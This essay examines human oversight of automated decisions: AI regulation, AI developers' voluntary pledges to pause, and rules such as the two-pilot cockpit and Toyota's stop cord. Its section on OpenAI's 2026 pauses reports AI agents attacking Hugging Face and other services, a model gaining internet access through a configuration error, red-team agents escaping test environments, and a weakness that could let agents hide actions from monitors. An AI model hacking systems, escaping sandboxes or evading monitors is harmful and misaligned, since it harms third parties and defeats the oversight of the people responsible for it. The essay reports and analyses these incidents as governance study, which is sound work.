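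The Uber ruling gives companies a reason to keep good records, because a company that can't show what its reviewers did may lose. The SCHUFA test is less precise. How strongly a bank relies on a score depends partly on how often the bank overrides it, and override rates are ambiguous for the reasons described above. A bank may check every file and still follow the score 98% of the time because the score is excellent.

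### Laws that change the test

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. That is a stricter test than asking whether a person took any part, so it is harder to pass off a nominal review as a real one. But the Act also makes it easier to have no review, because it lets organisations make most solely automated decisions provided that they tell people, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

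The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, separately from the Omnibus that delayed the AI Act. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The safeguards for contesting the decision would stay.

Both changes have advantages. A company that can automate a decision openly has less reason to pay people to click, and a person who knows that a machine decided knows what to contest. But both changes shift the burden of challenging decisions to the people affected. Only 18% of refusals led to an appeal even when admission to a nursing facility was at stake, and someone refused a small loan may be less likely to appeal.

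By contrast, the EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, and requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account or end the contract. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the systems. The directive also protects staff from dismissal and other penalties for doing so. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

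That last provision addresses the pressure that naviHealth's former staff described, and it goes further than Article 14 of the AI Act, which does not cover penalties. It may be hard to enforce, because a platform that dismisses someone for overriding too often can say that the person worked too slowly, and the same person will often have done both. Neither the directive nor the AI Act specifies how many staff are enough.

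In 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, and required a human reviewer where the system was the main basis for the decision. He objected that its notification duties were too broad. In September 2026 the state adopted a law against firing by AI alone. The value of such a law depends on what counts as "alone". If a manager's approval is enough, an employer can comply by having managers approve a weekly list of names. The rule would be much harder to evade under the Amsterdam court's test of whether the manager actually influenced the result.

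### Aged care in Australia

In Australia, the government openly took the decision away from the reviewer. Support at Home, which pays for care for older people living at home, began on 1 November 2025. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, whose algorithm places the person in one of eight main funding levels. Under the new programme, assessors lost the power to override a result they thought was wrong.

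There is a reasonable case for removing the human override. Two assessors may judge the same person differently, and it is unfair for funding to depend on which one visits. People who can override an algorithm sometimes make its results less fair, as Green found with American judges. If the override had produced mostly errors or favouritism, removing it would be an improvement.

But a questionnaire can't ask about everything, and the assessor is the only one in the process who has seen the person's home. Without an override, an assessor who believes the result is wrong can either accept it or change the answers until the tool gives a better one. Changing the answers would corrupt the data the government needs to find out whether the tool works. The person can ask for a review of the decision, but then someone who already needs help has to organise an appeal.

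A middle course would be to let assessors override the tool if they give written reasons, and to audit the overrides. If assessors raised the funding level in 8% of cases and independent experts agreed with most of those changes, the tool would need correcting. By removing the override, the government also lost an easy way to learn about the tool's mistakes.

### What a regulator would need to log

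HHS OIG recommends that Medicare regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor that handled it. That would reveal unusual patterns of refusal. To tell whether somebody actually reviewed the cases, a regulator would also need records of:

- when the reviewer opened and closed each case, and which documents they looked at
- what the machine recommended, what the reviewer decided, and the reasons for any difference
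- how many cases each reviewer had that day
- any target, bonus or disciplinary action connected with speed or with agreeing with the machine
- whether anyone appealed, who decided the appeal, and whether it brought new information.

Most of these records are easy to fake once people know a regulator is watching. If the regulator flags reviews shorter than two minutes, reviewers can leave a file open without reading it. The records are more useful for finding suspicious cases than for proving that a review was good.

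A random recheck is much harder to fake. Independent reviewers take a sample of cases, including ones that nobody appealed, and decide them without seeing the machine's or the original reviewer's decision. Rechecking 1% of the insurer's 2,000 daily cases means reviewing 20. At ten minutes each, that takes 200 minutes, less than half of one person's working day.

After 50 working days, 1,000 cases would have been rechecked. Suppose the independent reviewers find that the machine was wrong in 80 of them and that the original reviewers had corrected 20 of those. The catch rate is 25%, and with this sample size the true figure is probably between 15% and 35%. Rechecking resolves the ambiguity of the override rate because it measures the machine's errors separately from the reviewers' corrections. It depends on the independent reviewers being right, so two of them should decide each case where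 a recheck disagrees with the original result.

The regulator would also have to require companies to keep the records long enough. The AI Act requires a system's automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, but Frances Walter waited more than a year for a judge to decide her case.

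## Do AI developers keep their own promises to stop?

A regulator can order an insurer to hand over the records of its reviews, but most promises by AI companies to stop developing or releasing a dangerous model are voluntary. The company writes the promise, judges when it applies, and can rewrite it. Several of these promises have become more expensive to keep since 2023, and how the companies responded is a good test of how reliable such promises are.

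### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, saying which severe risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep a risk below its threshold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed this promise to halt.

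The promise set no numerical thresholds and left companies to define their own, in consultation with governments and others. The text describes the commitments as voluntary. A company that sets a high threshold, or concludes that its model falls just short of one, can keep the promise without ever stopping.

### Anthropic's first pledge to pause

Anthropic had already made a more specific promise. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Models with more dangerous abilities needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this commitment perhaps the most notable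 aspect of the policy.

Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model for dangerous abilities each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power. Anthropic aimed to set the warning point at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become a real concern. If the danger began at 60 units, the warning point would be 10. A model tested at 9 units would pass, but the next test, at 36, would catch it before it reached 60. If a model passed the warning point and the safeguards for the next level weren't ready, training would stop.

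Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep their existing models. It allowed itself an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state's reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe. In a footnote, it explicitly ruled out using catastrophic risk from other companies' models to justify such risk from its own.

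Anthropic's board could change any part of the pledge after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, so the pledge bound Anthropic only as long as the board wanted it to.

### Changes in 2024 and 2025

The exception soon grew. Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

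Anthropic also made smaller changes to its policy. It finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, according to its policy log (Anthropic, 2026). The new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months, which Anthropic justified by arguing that rushing makes tests worse. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. That May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at this level came from elsewhere.

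Each change had a reason, and some of the same updates added new thresholds. Anthropic also disclosed its own lapses, which few companies do unless a regulator requires it. Even so, all the changes listed here made the policy easier to comply with.

The policy did work in one important case. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, including software that blocks help with chemical and biological weapons. It did so as a precaution, without a disaster to prompt it and without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold. This tested the policy less than a pause would have, because the safeguards were feasible and Anthropic could keep selling the models.

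### What version 3.0 still requires

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations call for developers to make a strong argument that their models won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

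It still commits to delay development and release in two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can argue that the risk is contained, unless it loses its lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic will then wait until its own safeguards are as good.

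A "highly capable" model is one that could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security.

Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is when the pressure to continue is strongest. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it would have that freedom without any policy.

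The new version keeps the ASL-3 protections. It adds a Risk Report every three to six months, which must also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally if they pose significant extra risks.

Anthropic dropped one threshold from its policy shortly before it might have had to declare that a model had crossed it. The threshold was for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model hadn't crossed the threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy kept only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6,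 so outsiders mainly lost a binding requirement rather than information.

### Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pledge

Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change. Tests don't show clearly when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Governments have been slow to act. Some of the safeguards for future models may also be impossible for one company to build. The research institute RAND, for example, says that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers isn't currently possible.

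Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the pledge gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would mean a costly pause.

The main argument is about competition. If a careful developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful will set the pace. Some invented numbers show when this holds. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to get ahead, and the risk of catastrophe is 2% if the careful one leads and 4% if the careless one does. The overall risk is 3%. A pause would let the careful company halve its own risk to 1%, but would raise the rival's chance of leading from 50% to 80%. The overall risk becomes

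0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 4% = 3.4%

so the pause makes everyone less safe. If the rival's chance rose only to 60%, the risk would fall to 2.8% and the pause would be worthwhile. The break-even point is a chance of two in three.

The argument against pausing is strong for a pause of a year or more but much weaker for one of a few weeks. A company estimating how far it would fall behind also has a commercial interest in the answer. The policy says that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

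### How critics replied

Some critics objected mainly that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version of the policy, largely concedes this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might. But he accepts that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way.

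In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he thinks admitting this is better than quietly breaking the commitments later.

Williams and Freund also came to view the change more favourably than they did at first, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still have three worries about the change. The pledge made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. An actual pause would have shown the public that the danger was serious, in a way that a Risk Report won't. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken their own promises without adding the reports.

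Unclear tests don't quite justify dropping the pledge either. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could treat it as dangerous, as Anthropic did in 2025, or let an outside body decide. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and decides what to leave out of the public reports. Version 3.2 improved this slightly by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review.

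### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks associated with a model's "High" capabilities before releasing it. For "Critical" capabilities, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder.

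In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI added that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, establish that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled out this clause.

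The public announcement is a safeguard because it would make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its rules unnoticed. The condition about overall risk is less reassuring. Suppose a rival's release has raised the risk of a disaster to 2%, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would raise it to 2.1%. OpenAI could reasonably say that this isn't a meaningful increase. If ten companies each weakened their safeguards by the same reasoning, the risk would reach 3%.

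This is the excuse that Anthropic's first policy had rejected. By 2026 the promises of both companies depended on what their rivals did.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI did stop some of its work that summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. Both pauses described below affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

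| | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | RL training of the latest models intended for release | RL training and internal use of frontier models |
| How long | Two weeks | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that the Astra model had Critical hacking abilities | A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access |
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI |

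The August pause was part of a wider slowdown. Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. On 18 August its largest planned RL run was still on hold, though smaller training runs continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays".

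The same post describes a new rule for stopping agents. Software monitors a model's activity and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the responsible staff. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This is a good design because uncertainty leads to a stop, and staff don't have to prove that something is wrong before they act. A locomotive's alerter similarly stops the train when the engineer is inactive. But an agent could still have about an hour to act, which is longer than it took Knight Capital to lose $460 million. The monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing it covers.

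These measures didn't prevent the September incident, which came about a month after OpenAI announced them. During the second pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and restarted training.

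Outsiders could check little of this. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, the AI evaluators METR and Redwood Research published results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

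### When the customer wants the limit removed

In these cases the pressure to continue came from rivals or the company's own schedule, but when the issue was weapons, it came from a customer that could punish the company.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" for autonomous weapons. That wording alone doesn't require a human in the loop to approve each attack, and it doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate.

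Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current frontier models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses". *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet PJ Media, also says that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents, and that officials worried it might refuse a lawful task during an operation.

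In February 2026 President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. The department began removing Claude from its work and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products on department work. Anthropic kept its two limits and went to court.

The courts have split, partly because the government used two laws:

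- In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled one designation unlawful. That law concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and the judge found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it.
- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. This law covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate how a system works.

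ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority of the court in Washington had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". These judges thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon thought its contract allowed. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought this stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress had intended. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and the company said it was considering a further appeal.

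Both sides have a reasonable argument. A commander can't rely on software that may refuse an order, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces fight. But the government can usually buy from someone else. Excluding a supplier from defence work, including work done by other contractors, goes further than not renewing its contract, and it shows other suppliers what they might lose by setting a similar limit.

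The ruling also complicates kill-switch requirements. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep the ability to cut off a customer's use of their systems, while the appeals court's reading of procurement law lets the department treat a supplier as a risk partly because of what it could do to its own model. Congress would need to decide which concern takes priority when the customer is the military.

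### Do the pauses show that voluntary rules work?

OpenAI's August pause is the strongest evidence that AI developers keep their promises to stop, because one of its two triggers was a risk that the company's Preparedness Framework was written to address. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities, and the framework requires safeguards during development at that level. In a September post, OpenAI says it was acting on its commitment to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard.

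But the other trigger was a real attack on another company, and nobody can tell what OpenAI would have done about Astra without it. Before July, OpenAI didn't monitor all the training and other work in which models used tools, and it widened the coverage only afterwards. The September pause also followed an incident, but a much smaller one, which suggests that the company had become quicker to stop.

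The pauses were also short, lasting 25 days in total, or about 7% of a year. According to OpenAI, they stopped training and internal work but not the service it sells. By the earlier calculation, a delay that short is unlikely to let a rival take the lead, so the pauses don't show that a company would stop for a year. OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in 2026, which could lose it sales as well as time, and Anthropic paused some of its training environments.

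Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence that a company can keep a promise before anything goes wrong, even when doing so could seriously hurt its business. But Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause in the same month the dispute became public. One possible explanation is that refusing the Pentagon risked the business of one very large customer, while a long pause could have ended Anthropic's position as a leading developer. The limits on weapons and surveillance were also easier to apply because the Pentagon was specifically asking Anthropic to remove them, whereas the pledge to pause depended on ambiguous tests.

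A fair count would have to include cases where a company should have stopped and didn't. Companies announce their pauses but have little reason to announce that they considered pausing and went ahead. Risk Reports may reveal some of these decisions at Anthropic, if the company describes them candidly.

### Calls for binding rules

Anthropic says in its own policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. It adds that any governments doing this through national laws should try to align their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. Williams and Freund think a company that blames competition for dropping its pledge should push harder for such laws than Anthropic has.

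California, New York and the EU have begun to require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but that duty doesn't by itself require the frameworks to include a promise to stop. The White House accord of September 2026 is unenforceable, so it leaves the decision to stop with the companies.

A binding rule would change the effect of a pause. If the careless company in the example also had to halve its risk before continuing, the two companies would remain equally likely to lead, and the overall risk would fall from 3% to 1.5%. This requires a law that covers every serious competitor, including foreign ones, and someone outside the companies who can tell when a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic found that its own staff often couldn't tell, so a regulator would need access to the models during training and a rule for what happens when the tests are inconclusive.

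## Which rules have held, and why?

A rule can fail to last even when it is law, as the slaughter-line limits show, and some practices last without legal force. Three arrangements have survived long pressure to save labour or keep production moving. A law requires two pilots in an airliner's cockpit, a union contract restricts automation in ports on the US East and Gulf Coasts, and Toyota lets assembly workers stop the line as a matter of company practice.

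### From five people in the cockpit to two

In the 1950s an airliner's cockpit might hold a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, an article in the Bosnian edition of Forbes. Better equipment replaced the radio operator and the navigator. The flight engineer, who looked after the engines and fuel, stayed longer, partly because American rules required one on airliners above a certain weight. In the mid-1960s the US regulator replaced that weight limit with an assessment of crew workload, and smaller jets such as the Boeing 737 began flying with two pilots.

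Pilots' unions fought to keep a third crew member in the cockpit. In 1981 the main American union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), threatened a national stoppage, and President Reagan appointed a task force to settle the question. The union agreed beforehand to accept the result, and the task force concluded that safety didn't justify a third crew member.

Two-pilot jets had been flying alongside three-person ones for about fifteen years, so the task force could compare their accident records. A well-organised union lost the third crew position once there was good evidence that two people were as safe as three. No such record exists for large airliners flown by one pilot.

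### The push for one pilot in cruise

EU rules require two pilots on every passenger jet. In 2017 the manufacturers Airbus and Dassault asked the EU's aviation safety regulator, EASA, to review whether one could be enough. Airbus also worked with the airline Cathay Pacific on long-haul flights in which one pilot would be alone in the cockpit most of the time. Forbes BiH lists the arguments in favour: little happens during cruise, airlines would save on salaries and training, and pilots are in short supply.

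EASA commissioned a study from the Dutch and German aerospace centres. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, considered flights on which one pilot sleeps for part of the cruise while the other flies alone. They went through a list of situations, such as a fire, a fuel leak or a sick passenger, and asked in each case what the second pilot contributes today and what could replace that. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. The main problems were:

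- *Incapacitation.* In an earlier simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no instrument that could do this as well. A cabin attendant who looked in every 15 minutes would find a collapsed pilot after 7.5 minutes on average, and some cargo flights have no cabin crew.
- *Waking up.* Grogginess can impair a pilot's thinking for up to 35 minutes after sleep. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people have only 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask before they can no longer act usefully.
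- *Cross-checking.* In one simulated emergency, a lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and nobody corrected the mistake until the other pilot returned.
- *Fatigue.* In the sleep experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
- *Toilet breaks.* The experiments assumed that the second pilot would be away for 150 minutes, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average.

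The researchers concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is weaker than showing that single-pilot cruise is dangerous. They couldn't judge how well the new cockpit systems would work because the manufacturers hadn't given them details. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did normally, although by then the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit. The sleep experiment had few participants, so it could easily have missed a difference.

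The study also found little economic benefit in flying with fewer pilots. Airlines might save money on long routes, but probably only if regulators also relaxed the limits on working hours, and the researchers saw no sign of that. This may have helped the two-pilot rule survive, because its opponents couldn't point to a large saving from changing it alone.

EASA originally planned to decide on reduced-crew operations in 2027 but has delayed the decision to 2030 (Goytia 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). It now wants manufacturers to develop "smart cockpit" technology and prove its safety benefit on flights with two pilots before anyone considers smaller crews. Testing with two pilots is a good way to get evidence because both are still there if the technology fails, but it can't fully show how a pilot performs alone.

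The dispute isn't over. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects that advanced automation efforts such as Airbus's Dragonfly may remain research projects for some years. But ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) warns that the pressure for smaller crews continues.

Requiring two pilots also doesn't guarantee that either is alert. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) reports that 76.8% of 7,200 respondents had briefly fallen asleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. The survey came from a pilots' association, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer it. Even so, an airline can obey the two-pilot rule with schedules that exhaust both pilots, and both could fall asleep, as both crew members did at Hoxie.

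### The dockworkers' contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts. Its agreement with the employers' group USMX covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. USMX's *Master Contract* runs until 30 September 2030.

The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". By itself this would be a weak ban, since one person pressing a button might count as interaction. Other clauses are more specific:

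- Ports may not use remotely operated cranes to load and unload ships.
- New cranes that stack containers in the yard may be remotely operated, but a union member must control how they move cargo to and from ships and trucks. While a terminal is serving both, it needs at least one operator per crane.
- An employer must notify the union before buying new technology and negotiate staffing. If local talks and then a joint committee fail, an arbitrator decides.
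- The union can request an independent audit of new technology. A company that has broken the rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour.

The talks can take 180 days before a dispute goes to arbitration, so the union can delay partial automation but can't simply veto it. At the top basic wage of $54 an hour, the $10,000 fine would pay 23 people for an eight-hour day, so a terminal that broke the rules to avoid hiring two or three operators would lose money if an audit caught it.

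Employers agreed to raise basic pay for experienced workers from $39 to $63 an hour. The union claims they must also now consult it much earlier about new technology, Supply Chain Dive reports. In return for job protection, the union accepted more technology. Fortune's *Dockworkers approve 6-year contract* (2025) says ports have more leeway to modernise but must hire new workers when they do. The previous contract already banned full automation, as S&P Global (2023) reported, so keeping the ban wasn't a new concession by employers.

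The union had leverage because it could close a whole coast. Its members struck for three days in October 2024, and President Biden declined to use his legal power to order them back to work. Shippers could send only some of their cargo through the West Coast, and the cost of waiting grew every day. The employers offered the large pay rise to end the strike, and the two sides settled their dispute over automation in January under the threat of another strike.

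A union that gives up such a limit may find it hard to make up for the concession later. West Coast dockworkers had accepted automation in earlier contracts, and in 2023 they had less success in offsetting those allowances, according to S&P Global. Their tentative agreement set the number of mechanics at automated terminals but left the automation in place.

The evidence that automation makes ports faster is weak, although critics say the eastern contract makes ports less productive. Port operators told *Fortune* that American ports are falling behind more automated ones such as Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. However, the consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The Future of Automated Ports* (2018) that automation cut operating costs by 15% to 35% but reduced productivity by 7% to 15%. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports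 were generally no more productive than conventional ones. The contract therefore probably burdens port operators more through higher wages than through slower ports, though results at older automated terminals may understate what newer equipment can do.

The union's president, Harold Daggett, warned members that taking jobs and then not turning up for them could undermine the aim of outperforming automation, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*.

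### Toyota's stop cord

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who finds a fault or falls behind pulls a cord above the line. (Some plants now use a button.) Jeffrey Liker describes what happens next in *The Toyota Way* (2004):

1. A light on an overhead board shows where the problem is, and a sound calls the team leader. The line keeps moving.
2. The team leader has until the car reaches the end of the work station, usually less than a minute, to deal with the problem.
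3. If the leader succeeds, they cancel the signal and the line never stops.
4. If they don't, that section of the line stops. A few spare cars between sections let the rest of the plant carry on for several minutes.
5. The team looks for the cause so that the fault doesn't happen again.

The worker doesn't have to prove that the problem justifies stopping the line, because the line will stop unless somebody solves the problem. Pulling the cord also usually causes little disruption. In a 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, Kazuhiro Mishina reported that each worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and typically only one of those pulls stopped the line.

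Suppose a stop idles 50 people for a minute, and one pull in 12 causes a stop. The company then loses an average of about four minutes of labour per pull. If the worker instead lets a badly fitted part go by, and someone has to spend an hour taking the finished car apart, the company loses 60 minutes. If the same fault affects the next 20 cars, it loses 20 hours. The company therefore gains from most pulls within days, even if it considers only cost.

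However, Toyota's managers don't always welcome a stop. At Georgetown, cars with defective seats continued down the line, and workers replaced the seats later. Mishina reports that one reason was the cost of stopping the line until a new seat arrived. The practice of stopping the line was weakest where a stop was expensive and the fault could be fixed later.

American workers could use the system too. In 1984 Toyota and General Motors (GM) reopened a closed GM factory in Fremont, California, as a joint venture called NUMMI, with mostly the same workers and the same union. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) compared it with a GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. NUMMI needed 19 hours of labour to assemble a car, against 31 at Framingham, and had about a third as many defects. The cord was only one of many differences. Paul Adler's study of NUMMI, *Time-and-Motion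 Regained* (1993), describes a strong commitment to avoid layoffs, which gave workers less reason to fear that solving problems would eliminate their jobs.

GM found it harder to change its own plants. The sociologist Ruth Milkman studied one in Linden, New Jersey, for *Farewell to the Factory* (1997). GM had modernised the plant in the mid-1980s and trained workers to put quality first, but the workers said supervisors soon put output first again. A worker told to report every fault will soon stop if the supervisor's job depends on how many cars are built. Helper and Henderson (2014), in *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*, argue that Toyota's practices depended on trust between workers and managers, which GM couldn't create by copying their visible parts.

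The habit of stopping also failed to protect Toyota's own subsidiary Daihatsu, where in 2023 an independent committee found widespread cheating in safety tests and blamed extremely tight development schedules. Stopping an assembly line soon saves repair work, but when an engineer delays a new model to repeat a test, the cost is obvious and the benefit may never be visible.

### Five possible explanations

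The table compares five features that might help a rule last. The last column tests each against a rule or safeguard that failed.

| Feature | Two-pilot cockpit | Dock contract | Toyota's cord | Failed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever wants less protection must prove it is safe | Yes | No | No | Anthropic's pledge to pause: yes |
| Whoever pays for a stop also gains from it | Partly | No | Yes | Halting Knight Capital's router: yes |
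| An organised group gains from the rule | Yes | Yes | Partly | Pork-line speed limit: yes |
| Failure is public | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Two people in the cockpit after Germanwings: yes |
| Protection returns when performance slips | No | Partly | Yes | German machine guards: no |

No feature is clearly present in all three cases where the rules lasted, and four of the five cases where they failed had the feature in question. Each feature helps only under certain conditions, if at all.

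The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce, as it is for lone pilots and one-person trains. Anthropic's first pledge also required the company to have safeguards ready before it continued, but Anthropic could rewrite the pledge when meeting that requirement became too hard. EASA's rule is safer because Airbus can't change it.

Financial gain seems to protect a practice only if the gain is frequent. Toyota saves money every day by stopping its production line. Knight Capital would also have saved money by halting its router quickly, but failures on that scale are rare.

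Organised support isn't enough to preserve a rule if the supporters lack leverage. The meatpackers' union won a court ruling that restored the speed limit for pork lines, but the regulator then issued waivers. The dockworkers, by contrast, could make it expensive for employers to break or refuse an agreement.

Rules adopted quickly after a public failure don't always last. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people aboard. Within days, EASA recommended that two people always be in the cockpit. The following year it let airlines decide after assessing the risks, and several later dropped the practice. Relaxing the recommendation may have been reasonable, since having a cabin attendant in the cockpit creates security risks too.

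The German machine guards fit the automatic-return explanation well, because workers often left a guard bypassed after finishing the task that required the bypass. Toyota does the opposite. Liker recounts that when a manager at the Georgetown plant was proud of a month without a stop, Fujio Cho, who ran the plant, told him he must be hiding problems and asked him to remove spare stock so that the problems would show. The track-inspection waiver's return clause is too new to count as evidence, and the two-pilot rule has lasted without an automatic-return mechanism.

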